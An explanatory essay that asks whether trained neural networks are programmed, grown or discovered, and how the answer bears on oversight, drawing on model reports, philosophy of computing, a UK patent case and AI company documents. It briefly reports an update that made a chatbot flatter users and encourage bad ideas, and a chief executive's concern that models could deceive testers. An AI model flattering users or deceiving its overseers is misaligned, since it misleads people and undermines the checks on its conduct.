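# Are trained neural networks programmed, grown or discovered, and how oversight depends on the answer

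## What developers write and what training produces

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output, such as a prediction. Its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations) and its weights (adjustable numbers) together determine what output each input gives. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of weights. Developers write code, assemble data and define a score, but they do not choose the weights one by one. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them to improve the score.

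Some people say that developers program a neural network, some that they grow it, and some that training discovers it. The choice of description affects oversight, which is the checking, testing, monitoring and correction of AI systems by the people responsible for them. Someone who thinks of a network as a program will look for its author and its specification (the statement of what it must do), while someone who thinks of it as a natural object will study it by experiment.

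### Architecture, data and objective

In 2026, two open projects published enough detail to show who decides what when a language model is made. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, trained from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, from a project led by Swiss public research institutions.

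Developers write the architecture as ordinary source code. In Instella-MoE, the code specifies 27 layers. All but one contain 64 "experts", which are small sub-networks, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through six of them, plus two more that every token shares. The developers chose the numbers 64 and six, but which six experts handle a given token depends on the weights, which are set by training. A rule that the developers wrote to spread the work evenly also influences the selection. Developers use trial and error for the architecture too. Liu and colleagues added a gate to the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, and in a test on 200 billion tokens the average benchmark score rose from 49.86 to 50.33 with the gate.

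The first and longest phase of Instella-MoE's training used 7.1 trillion tokens of data. No team could read that much, so developers select data at this scale using rules, small trials and other models. Xu and colleagues admitted a new source of text only if it was public, passed a licence review and improved results in a trial run in which it replaced 30 per cent of the final phase's data. For web text in the hundred languages with the most material, they kept the 10 per cent of documents rated highest by a quality classifier, which was itself trained. Even so, one collection of image captions contained scraps of the instructions for writing captions, and the partly trained model occasionally repeated those instructions instead of describing a picture, which nobody on the team had programmed or wanted it to do.

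The objective is the score that training improves. In a language model's first phase of training, the objective is nearly always to predict the next token. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so the loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. People choose this formula and can write exceptions into it. For example, Xu and colleagues leave a random subset of tokens out of the scoring to keep the model from learning to recite its training text word for word. The formula contains nothing about grammar, geography or politeness. If a network learns any of these in its first phase, it does so because learning them lowers the loss.

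### A weight that nobody typed

The training loop is a short piece of code that repeats four operations. It runs the network on some examples, computes the loss, works out which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

A model with one weight computes its output as *w*·*x*, where *x* is the input and the weight *w* starts at 0. It has one training example, with input 2 and target 6. The loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², and its slope, the rate at which it changes as *w* changes, is 4(2*w* − 6). At each step, the training loop multiplies the slope by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from *w*.

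| Step | Weight before | Output | Loss | Slope | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 | 2.976 |

Each step removes four-fifths of the remaining distance, so *w* approaches 3. The developer typed the 2, the 6, the starting 0, the 0.1 and the rule for updating, but not the 3. If the target in the data were 8, the same code would lead to 4. With a step size of 0.25, the weight would alternate between 0 and 6 forever, and with anything larger it would move further from 3 at every step.

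In this example the developer could have divided 6 by 2 and typed in the result. Developers of a language model can't calculate the weights this way, and they have to find even the step size by experiment. After small trials, Xu and colleagues doubled the peak step size (practitioners say "learning rate") for their 8-billion-weight model, but this worked badly at full scale. The same run also lacked most of its best English web text, mathematics and code, because the files were scattered across personal directories and the launch scripts found only some of them. The team discarded the run and started again with the old step size and the complete data. Trials also favoured doubling the step size for the 70-billion-weight model, and the team kept that change. They then trained this model on half the intended number of tokens, because they wanted the computers for their next model. All of these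 decisions and accidents affected the final weights, though nobody chose any weight directly.

### Training on tasks and preferences

After the first phase of training, a language model continues documents. Further training turns it into an assistant, and what developers write and what training produces change from stage to stage.

In supervised fine-tuning, the network trains on examples of good conversations, about 3.7 million of them in the text portion of the Apertus data. Developers can use these examples to teach a particular habit without writing a rule for it. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a model never learns to leave tools such as calculators alone if its examples mention tools only where the assistant uses them, so they added lists of available tools to 131,557 conversations in which the assistant answers without using any. People chose the habit and how to teach it, but other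 language models had written much of the text used, including worked solutions to mathematics problems that an early version of Apertus had failed eight times in a row.

In reinforcement learning, the network no longer gets example answers to imitate. It attempts a problem, an automatic checker grades the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The Apertus problems included mathematics with known answers, programming contests, and instructions that a program can check were followed. The smaller model made roughly a million attempts. People chose the problems and the checks, and the network learned from text it had generated itself.

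For the many requests that have no checkable answer, developers train models on preferences. The smaller Apertus model generated twelve answers to each prompt, a second language model scored them for helpfulness, and training shifted the weights towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. Xu and colleagues chose the scoring model and the word "helpfulness", but the several million scores came from that model, which somebody else had trained.

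Apertus also has a charter, a published set of principles for the model's conduct. In a short final stage of training, again for the smaller model, a judge model compared each answer with the charter and wrote comments on how the answer could follow it more closely. Training then moved the network towards the answers that such comments would have prompted. The stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours. The team released the larger model without this stage because its mathematics had got worse in trials. After the release, they traced the problem to a mismatched setting in the software that splits text into tokens.

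The finished model also receives a system prompt, an instruction that the software places before the user's message. The Apertus default is two sentences long and states the model's name, its maker and the kinds of input it accepts. People write the prompt in plain language and can replace it in a minute without changing any weights. Of everything developers write after the architecture, it looks the most like programming. But the network responds to such instructions only because of its training. Roughly 250,000 of the Apertus training conversations referred to the model's identity, mostly through their system prompts.

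### The levels of ordinary software

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out six "levels of abstraction" that the philosopher Giuseppe Primiero proposed in 2016 for describing a computer system, from what people want it to do to what its circuits do. An intention is a request for a system that solves a problem. A specification turns the request into requirements. An algorithm is a procedure that meets the requirements, and source code expresses the procedure in a programming language. Machine code is the translation that a processor can run, and execution is the physical process of running it. Each level defines the function that the level below has to realise, usually in one of many possible ways. Several algorithms can meet the same specification, for example, and several programs can implement the same algorithm.

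The encyclopedia's example is a smartphone app that filters out nuisance calls. The table lists a language model beside it, using Apertus as the example.

| Level | Call-filtering app | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Users want no more calls from call centres | A public research project wants an open assistant for many languages |
| Specification | Keep a blacklist, update it every *n* days, block calls from numbers on it and let the others through | A charter of principles and a set of benchmarks, with no account of the right answer to most questions |
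| Algorithm | Search the list for the incoming number | A written procedure for training; for answering, only "compute the layers, pick a token, repeat" |
| Source code | The developers' program | The developers' code for the layers and the training loop, plus a file of weights |
| Machine code | The compiler's translation of the program | The compiler's translation of the code, which reads the weights as data |
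| Execution | The phone's processor runs the instructions | Processors multiply and add the numbers |

Safety standards for aircraft and car software require a record that links each piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to produce such a record for a neural network. Under the aviation standard, engineers refine each broad requirement into low-level requirements, which are precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argued that this middle layer generally cannot exist for the tasks people give to neural networks. If engineers could break pedestrian recognition down into such precise requirements, they could program it by hand. They use networks because decades of trying to do this in computer vision produced worse results.

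Aravantinos and Diehl replace the missing layer with the training data, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which covers the loss, the step size, the random seeds and anything else needed to reproduce the weights. They split the source code into the part that people write and the weight values. Low-level tests disappear along with the low-level requirements, and the remaining tests work differently, since nobody can expect a network to pass all of them. Requirements are also hard to link to specific data. "Recognise obstacles in an urban context", for example, applies equally to every picture in a collection of city streets, so it doesn't justify including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, to which engineers could link individual pictures.

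Their analysis covers networks that learn one stated job from labelled examples. A general-purpose language model departs further from the ordinary pattern, because its longest phase of training comes before anyone has stated most of its jobs. A later version of Primiero's scheme, reported in *Central Themes and Open Questions in the Philosophy of Computer Science* (2025), separates a functional specification from a design specification. For a trained network, people write at least some of the functional specification, but they do not write the design specification, which would set out how the task breaks into steps. Training may still leave an algorithm in the weights that nobody wrote. Whether it does depends on what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm, which is the subject of theories of implementation.

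### Which side gives way

The same sentence can be a specification or a scientific description, depending on whether people correct the system or the sentence when the two disagree. Suppose an app's developers specify that "the app blocks every call from a number on the blacklist". If a call from a listed number gets through, they repair the app. A researcher who has never seen the documentation might make fifty test calls and write down the same sentence as a conclusion. If the fifty-first call gets through, the researcher corrects the sentence.

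The philosopher Raymond Turner calls this difference the direction of governance. People give a specification "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", in Turner's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A scientific model has no such jurisdiction, and scientists must revise it when it doesn't match its object. *Computational Intention* (Turner 2020) illustrates the point with a program *P* that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The condition of agreement is that, for all *x*, *y* and *z*, if *P* returns *z* for *x* and *y*, then *z* divides both and no larger number does. A programmer checking the program against its specification and a stranger who found the program and is guessing at its purpose will test the same condition. If the program returns 3 for 12 and 18, the programmer concludes that the program is wrong, and the stranger concludes that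 it computes something else. Which reaction is right depends on what people decide the formula is for, not on the formula itself.

They can also change their minds. According to Turner, before the call filter has a specification, someone has to find out what its users want, and any description of their wishes at that stage is a theory. If it turns out that they want to hear from their bank even when it uses a call centre, the description has to change. Once the description is stable, the developers adopt it as the standard for the app, and the theory has, in Wittgenstein's words, "hardened into a rule".

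The rule has another exception, since people revise specifications that prove too expensive or that misstate what the client wanted. Primiero's lecture slides, *Information in the Philosophy of Computer Science*, contain an accidental example. They show the addition of two numbers as a C program and then, one level up, as a procedure in near-English. The procedure returns an error if either number is zero, whereas the program adds whatever numbers it receives. Because the procedure is at the higher level, the rule puts the program at fault, but most readers would sooner correct the procedure.

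It is often unclear which text, if any, sets the standard for a trained network. Developers do not treat the training objective as the final standard, even though training does nothing except optimize it. In the Apertus run that the team discarded, the loss on text eventually recovered but the benchmark results did not, and the team did not accept the recovered loss as success. The charter has a better claim to be the standard, because an answer that departs from it is a reason to change the weights rather than the charter. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues report that about a quarter of the model's written-out reasoning in one experiment degenerated into repetition, they are describing the model, and a better measurement could overturn their finding.

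Many statements about AI systems fall between these cases. "The model declines to give dosage advice" might be a developer's promise or a tester's observation. A counterexample would show a defect in the model if the statement is a promise, but a mistake in the report if it is an observation. We also have to settle jurisdiction before we can say which behaviour counts as an error, and what kind of error it is.

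### Three views and two questions

The first view is that networks are *programmed*, meaning that people determine what the network does by writing instructions or their equivalent, which can include data and objectives. The second is that they are *grown*, meaning that people set the conditions for a process whose detailed product they neither design nor foresee. The third is that they are *discovered*, meaning that training finds a solution whose character is fixed by the task, the data and the space of possible networks that it searches. The one-weight network fits all three descriptions. The developer determined the weight of 3 by typing 2 and 6, the 3 came out of a loop that the developer set going, and the answer was 3 whatever the starting weight. The views diverge only in networks where nobody can work out the weights before training, or where more than one setting of the weights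 would satisfy everything the developers wrote.

Arguments for these views often confuse two questions, what kind of thing the weights are and how they came to be. The computer scientist Tomas Petricek (2020) offers a way to separate them in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, which compares trained networks with handwritten programs by how people run, construct, understand and verify them. Running them is almost the same, since in both cases a machine follows a long sequence of instructions on some data, but constructing them is plainly different. A weight of 3 gives the same output for every input whether a developer typed it or training reached it, so the history of the weights cannot by itself establish whether they are instructions, data or something else. Even if weights do work as instructions, it does not follow that anybody wrote them.

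Aravantinos and Diehl argue that weights are values in memory, and that training changes those values but not the code. This describes the files accurately, but it may not settle whether weights should count as code or data. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that the line between software and hardware is practical, and that programmers and circuit engineers draw it in different places depending on their work. The line between code and data may be similar. An engineer who maintains the training software has good reason to count the weights as data. Someone who has to explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer will find most of the explanation in the weights, whereas in ordinary software it would normally be in the program.

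How a system originated has more immediate consequences for people who must understand or verify it. Petricek notes that for any line of an ordinary program, however large, there should be someone who knows or once knew why it is there. Accounting for a single weight in a deep network would require going back through the entire learning process.

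## The case that networks are programmed

People who think networks are programmed can accept that nobody knows why a particular weight has its value. In their view, the weights are still instructions that a machine follows, and people decide what those instructions achieve when they choose the data, the objective and the architecture. Some AI companies have recently strengthened this view by describing in ordinary language how they want their models to behave, then using the text in training.

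Between 2022 and 2026, a patent application for a music recommender required British officials and judges to decide whether a neural network is a set of instructions.

### The Emotional Perception case

The company Emotional Perception AI applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends music by its emotional effect rather than by genre. In *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), Sir Anthony Mann, the High Court judge who heard the first appeal, explained how the system works. Training uses pairs of tracks, each with a description in words, such as "happy" or "relaxing". One network turns the descriptions into points in a space where similar descriptions lie close together. A second network places the same two tracks in another space by measurable properties such as timbre, speed and loudness. Training then adjusts the second network's weights to bring the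 distance between the tracks closer to the distance between their descriptions. After many pairs the weights are frozen, and the second network can place any new track so that the system can recommend tracks near it.

British law does not allow a patent on "a program for a computer … as such". In 2022 Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, refused a patent application involving a neural network on this ground. Thorpe reasoned that a programmer defines the problem and the approach to training, and that the network only builds a model within those boundaries.

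The company appealed to the High Court. After the hearing, Mann asked both sides to say what the computer was and where the program was. The Intellectual Property Office conceded that a network built directly as an electronic circuit runs no program. Mann did not rule on whether this concession was right, but much of the judgment depends on it. An ordinary computer can imitate such a circuit in software and process data in the same way. Mann concluded that if the circuit runs no program, the imitation doesn't either. Ordinary software runs underneath, but the network operates at a different level, and no human gave it the code for what it does there. Only the training software was a program. Mann allowed the appeal in November 2023, though he also remarked in the judgment that one might call the frozen weights instructions.

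The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in July 2024. Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". He added that the program is what makes the machine process information in one particular way rather than another (Lambert 2024, *Patents*). The weights do this, so they are a program. The company had argued that a program needs a human programmer, but Birss found no principle requiring one. He wrote, "How the program came into being is irrelevant" (quoted in A&O Shearman, *English Court of Appeal makes Emotional Perception neural network hard to patent*).

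The company then took the case to the Supreme Court, where it argued for a narrower definition of a computer as a device with a central processing unit that receives logical instructions and executes them in sequence. A network built as a circuit has no such unit. The company said that even a network running on a conventional computer contains no coded command telling any part of the machine to perform a particular logical function.

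The five justices ruled on 11 February 2026. They agreed that Birss had defined "computer" too broadly, according to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026). An oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox all process information, but nobody uses them to perform computations. The justices also rejected the company's definition, because it would tie the law to the kind of computer that is common now. The official summary, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), gives analogue and quantum computers as examples of what that definition would leave out. The justices defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in desired ways.

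The Supreme Court also disagreed with Birss about which part is the computer. Birss treated the network as the computer and its weights as the program. The law scholar Hannah Yee-Fen Lim objected in an article from NTU (2025) that a network is a mathematical model and can do nothing until hardware runs it. The Court avoids this problem by treating the machine as the computer and the whole network as the program, including its connections and activation functions as well as its weights. Many kinds of hardware can run the same network, so the network is not hardware. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) notes that this holds even if a manufacturer fixes the weights permanently into a circuit and produces identical copies.

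The company still won its appeal. Its claims involved hardware, and the justices held that this was enough to make the invention more than a program "as such". They sent the application back to the Intellectual Property Office, which had not yet considered whether the invention was new or inventive.

### What the ruling leaves open

A single weight does not look much like an instruction. In the model that computes *w*·*x*, the instruction is to multiply the input by the weight, and the weight's value, 3, is a number that the instruction uses. Birss would answer that the 3 makes the machine triple its input rather than double it. But by that test, much ordinary data would also count as a program. Adding a number to a call filter's blacklist changes how the phone processes the next call from that number, yet most engineers would call the blacklist data. The Supreme Court did not need to settle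 this because it treated the network as one set of instructions. Within that set, the weights distinguish one trained network from another with the same architecture.

A commenter on Tufty the Cat's patent blog post *Emotional Perception at the Court of Appeal* (2024) argued that a network is an algorithm, not a program, because people can implement it with or without a conventional computer. This would place the network one level above a program in the hierarchy of ordinary software. The justices' description of a network as an abstract model that different machines can run also fits an algorithm fairly well. But the objection does little to weaken the claim that networks are programmed, because a machine that implements an algorithm is also following instructions.

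Authorship is a bigger difficulty. According to IPPT, the justices held that the method of generating instructions makes no difference, and saw no justification for a legal distinction between those created by a computer and those created by a human. This is a sensible rule for patents, because without it a company could escape the exclusion by having one program write another. But the ruling doesn't decide whether the instructions have an author or who is responsible for their effects, so it is compatible with the view that a trained network is a program that nobody programmed.

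A network can meet the court's definition, including the word "desired", without its developers having intended every output, because people run it to get results they want. Nobody wanted the partly trained Apertus model to repeat the instructions for writing captions instead of describing a picture, but it followed its weights exactly as it did when it described a picture correctly. It was still a program, just as a call filter with a bug is. Developers can look for the faulty line in a call filter and ask what its author meant by it, but the Apertus repetition came from the data, not from a faulty line of code.

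### Training as a kind of compiling

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued in the essay *Software 2.0* (2017) that the programmer's work is in the data. In "Software 2.0", the source code consists of a dataset that shows the desired behaviour and an architecture that provides a rough skeleton of the network. Training compiles them into the finished network, as an ordinary compiler turns source code into machine code. Karpathy had tried to write weights by hand and found it hard, though language models wrote the weights for some small networks in 2026. In Karpathy's account, programmers collect, clean and label data, and when the network makes a mistake, they add examples of the case it got wrong.

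Much of this matches how developers work. When Xu and colleagues wanted Apertus to stop using tools it did not need, they added training conversations in which the assistant had tools but did not use them. An ordinary programmer might have written an "if" statement for the same purpose.

The comparison with compilers also answers the objection that weights cannot be a program because no human wrote them or could read them. Hardly anyone reads machine code either. Tufty the Cat pointed out that all software ends up as a string of ones and zeros that only a computer can read, and argued that it doesn't matter whether compiling or training produced the string. Bond's *AI Is Just a Computer Program After All* reports that the Court of Appeal reasoned similarly. If we credit programmers with machine code they have never seen, it seems inconsistent to deny developers credit for weights just because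 they never chose them.

But programmers get the credit because a compiler is built to preserve the meaning of their source code. The rules of a programming language determine which results a program *P* may give for an input *x*. A compiler is correct if, for every *P* and every *x*, the machine code it produces from *P* gives one of those results. Compilers have bugs, but engineers can recognise them because the source code and the rules of the language already determine which results are allowed. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that CompCert, a compiler for the C language, preserves meaning. A programmer can ignore the machine code because whatever the source code guarantees is also true of its translation.

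We can't state the same condition for training. Suppose we add a second weight, *b*, to the one-weight model, so that it computes *w*·*x* + *b*. The only training example is still the input 2 with the target 6. The loss is zero whenever 2*w* + *b* = 6, which is true for many pairs of weights.

| Starting weights (*w*, *b*) | Weights after training | Output for input 2 | Output for input 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
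| 0, 0 | 2.4, 1.2 | 6 | 25.2 |
| 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a step size of 0.1, the training loop takes the first pair of starting weights to its final values in one step. It does not change the other two pairs because their loss is already zero. All three networks fit the example perfectly but give different outputs for the input 10. None of them is a mistranslation, because the example and the architecture do not determine a right answer for 10.

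Someone who defends the comparison could count the starting weights as part of the source code too. Aravantinos and Diehl list the random seeds among the things developers would have to record to reproduce a network's weights. If the source includes everything like this, it does determine the result. But whatever training produced would then be what the source "meant", so no result could conflict with it and nobody could use it as a specification. Developers would also have to run the training to find out what they had written.

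Ordinary programming can also leave behavior unspecified. The C language leaves the results of certain operations undefined, so two correct compilers can produce programs that behave differently from the same code. But the C standard identifies these operations, and careful programmers avoid them. A database query specifies which records to return and leaves the search method to the software. The query still determines which records are correct, whereas a training set usually doesn't determine the correct outputs for inputs outside it. The comparison with compilers therefore shows that a program can be unreadable and machine-made, but not that the people who assembled the training data programmed everything the network does.

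### Systems built for a purpose

The linguist Emily Bender defends a different kind of human responsibility for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess or produces text. She describes these as separate systems, "all purpose-built" even where they share components, although people sell them as one thing that can learn anything.

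Bender also distrusts claims that language models have mysterious abilities. These claims rest on finite sets of test questions, and Bender considers them unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, produces the right outputs. Bender's alternative explanation for supposed reasoning abilities is that the system models which words tend to follow which, and people interpret its output as reasoning.

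People choose a language model's objective and can write it down exactly, but the objective scores predictions and does not describe how a network arrives at them. To predict the next token in a worked sum, a network could recall a similar sum from its training text or carry out the addition, and the loss formula does not favour either method. Bender asks for a theory of how the system produces its outputs, which nobody can get just by reading what the developers wrote. "Purpose-built" is also a loose description of a general-purpose model like Apertus.

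Bender's article quotes an 1843 letter in which the mathematician Ada Lovelace discussed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace wrote that the machine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" and cannot originate anything. Bender presents this as an early warning against hype, but it also expresses the idea that a machine is programmed, meaning that a programmer has to know how to do something before the machine can do it.

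Alan Turing replied to this idea in 1950. He expected that people would teach machines as well as program them, and thought the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing concluded that it seems strange to say that a learning machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Pavlovic (2024), in *Language processing in humans and computers*, quotes this passage and goes further, arguing that language models are an effect of the spontaneous evolution of the Web rather than a product of intelligent design.

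That gives the developers too little credit. They decided that Apertus would learn from only the best-rated tenth of the documents in its main languages, and that it would answer questions instead of continuing them. Turing himself took a more moderate position, allowing that a teacher can predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Developers can often move a network's behaviour in a direction they choose without knowing what has changed inside it, so they have some control over the system but not the kind of knowledge that Lovelace had in mind.

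### Intended behaviour in writing

In Karpathy's account, developers convey what they want mainly through examples. Two leading AI companies now also publish long documents that describe in plain language how their models should behave, much as the Apertus team did with its charter.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It covers whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, which rules nobody may override, and how the model should behave by default. At first OpenAI planned to use it to guide the people who write and rate training examples, and was still working on ways for models to learn directly from the text. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes one such method and applies it to OpenAI's safety policies.

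The method starts with a model that can reason in writing before it answers. Researchers put a user's request and the relevant policy into the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy and then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the researchers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to reason as if the policy were still in the prompt. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a grader that has the policy scores new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

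OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. The Model Spec said that models should not be sycophantic, for example, but in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that together these changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The passage on sycophancy had not changed, but it was only one of many influences on the weights.

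Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) contains a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the company's reasons and asks the model to use judgement. After the first phase of training, Anthropic writes, the network continues to predict whole documents, now including synthetic stories and other texts about Claude. It also trains on examples of an AI behaving well in conversations and tasks. Reinforcement learning then rewards both good performance and the character Anthropic intends. Anthropic has Claude models use the constitution to produce much of the training material, including conversations to which it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

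Anthropic writes in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the document. It also hopes that the constitution will work less like a cage and more like a trellis, a comparison that doesn't fit well with the idea that the document programs the model.

These documents still support the programmed view in a way that training data alone cannot. In Turner's terms, they have jurisdiction over the model, meaning that when the two disagree, the model is counted as wrong. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, as a developer would withdraw a faulty version of an app, rather than rewriting the Model Spec to permit flattery.

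The documents lack a reliable translation from text to weights. A compiler applies fixed rules to source code. In the methods that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, a language model reads a passage about, say, honesty, and writes or grades examples according to its own interpretation. Training then adjusts the weights to fit those examples or grades, along with everything else that it rewards. If the language model's interpretation is slightly wrong, the error can pass into the new model even if the text is right and the training code works perfectly. Developers can test for such errors, but they can't rule them out by checking the translator's rules, as Leroy and colleagues did for the CompCert compiler, because the translator is also a trained network.

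## The case that networks are grown

People who say that networks are grown argue that developers control the conditions of training but neither write nor control the weights it produces, and that the finished network can do things nobody planned. When it does something wrong, developers train it further or change its prompt, because there is no faulty line of code to edit. On this view, someone can know the training process thoroughly and still know very little about the network it produces.

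### One phrase, several conclusions

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped start the systematic study of what happens inside networks. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he compared them to an alien kind of organism that evolves under pressure from the training data, but warned that the comparison was speculative. He later said of networks on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". In his analogy, the architecture is a scaffold, the objective is a light, and circuits, which are connected parts of the network that work together, grow along the scaffold towards the light.

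One of Olah's examples is a neuron (a small calculating unit) that responds to cars, in a network that recognises objects in photographs. Nobody wrote the crude recipe it uses to spot a car. The neuron has strong connections to window, wheel and car-body detectors in the layer before it, and responds most when the windows are above the wheels.

For Olah, the fact that networks are grown raises both a scientific and a safety question about what is going on inside them. It also suggests studying them without deciding in advance what to look for, since training finds solutions that people did not know how to write. In the same interview, Olah compared the weights to a compiled program that researchers have to reverse-engineer. This is consistent with calling networks grown, because the comparison describes what the weights are rather than how they came to be.

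Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrowed the phrase from Olah. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) points out that a food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. A developer picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a grower picks the species, the water, the light and perhaps a trellis. Amodei concludes that developers can't reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour. He argues that talking to a model is a poor test for deception, so developers urgently need a way to look inside it, something like an MRI scan.

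Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a bleaker conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the two compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will affect its behaviour. On the book's website, *Why does gradient descent matter?* describes what training produces as a "mostly-working answer" that a simple optimiser happened to find, not one that an engineer chose. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers have "very little ability to make these AIs care about good things". He and Yudkowsky want to stop all work towards machines more intelligent than humanity.

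David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) is more concerned with vocabulary. Manheim argues that a model isn't software just because software creates and runs it. Software also edits and stores wedding photographs, and nobody calls the photographs software. Programmers write unit tests, which automatically check that each part of a program does what it should, and they fix a program that fails one. Developers of a generative model have no such set of tests. They try the model on benchmarks and expect some wrong answers. Manheim infers that people who think of AI as software will misjudge technical, ethical and political questions about it.

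The phrase alone does not establish any of these conclusions. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), observes that Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that AIs would have alien values, when he expected people to write AIs by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would shift as it rapidly improved itself. Defenders of the book reply that growing an AI adds a second problem, because developers can't set its initial aims precisely. If so, the fact that AIs are grown strengthens their case, but the case doesn't depend on it.

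### How far the premises hold

Developers control more than the conditions in which a network grows, because they can also show it the behavior they want. The Apertus team used training conversations to teach its model not to use tools it doesn't need, whereas a gardener can't show a tomato plant thousands of examples of the leaf it should grow. But the team did not choose the mechanism by which the network would acquire the habit.

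In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes how language models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan. He notes that developers train a model to predict words, and that in the process it becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and which turns out to have learned to drive. He also cautions that researchers still disagree about whether their tests of such abilities measure what they are meant to.

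"Unplanned" covers several different situations. Olah noted in 2021 that as language models got larger, their overall performance improved smoothly, but basic arithmetic improved suddenly at about 10 billion weights. Nobody had designed that jump. Developers now deliberately train models on mathematics, as the Apertus team did, so they are aiming for an ability that once came as a surprise. Other results were less surprising than they sound. Networks represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Finite Ape's blog post *The God Test* criticises a book for describing this as something the machines discovered by themselves. Nobody picked the numbers by hand, but researchers built the models so that statistics about a word's context would produce useful representations, and a linguist had defined meaning by such statistics as early as 1950.

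The claim about repairs describes usual practice, but it has exceptions. Many language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In a demonstration that Yudkowsky saw in 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce looked at which parts of a small model were most active when it made this mistake. Some of these parts usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded, but *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page on the book's website, adds that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program.

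Readers of Manheim's essay objected that ordinary software is less tidy than the essay suggests. Large programs have too many cases to test, and some contain constants that make sense only to the engineer who tuned them by trial and error. Nobody can foresee the output of a weather-forecasting program either. Amodei's own examples of systems that people understand in principle but not in detail include cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a few simple rules. People can write out all the rules and still be unable to predict the pattern, so unpredictability does not show that something was grown.

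Programmed systems and trained networks differ more in how well people can explain them than in how well people can predict them. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, found moves that its engineers would not have found themselves. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers could say what every number in it meant, because they would not have added a part without knowing its purpose. Nobody can do this for a large trained network. This is the strongest part of the argument that networks are grown, and it does not depend on the analogy with plants.

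### Training as development

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) work out the biological comparison in more detail in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*. Olah, in his 2021 note, and Yudkowsky both liken training to evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording instead liken training to the development of a single organism, and see evolution in the way designs spread among researchers.

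| Biology | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| Genes | The written description of a method |
| Development | Everything that turns the description into a working model, including coding and training |
| The organism's traits | The trained model's outputs |
| A generation | The papers at a major conference in one year |
| Natural selection | Researchers reuse some designs and abandon others |

Papers differ, they inherit features from earlier papers, and some features become more common while others disappear. As a small example, Liu and colleagues kept the gate in Instella-MoE because it raised benchmark scores.

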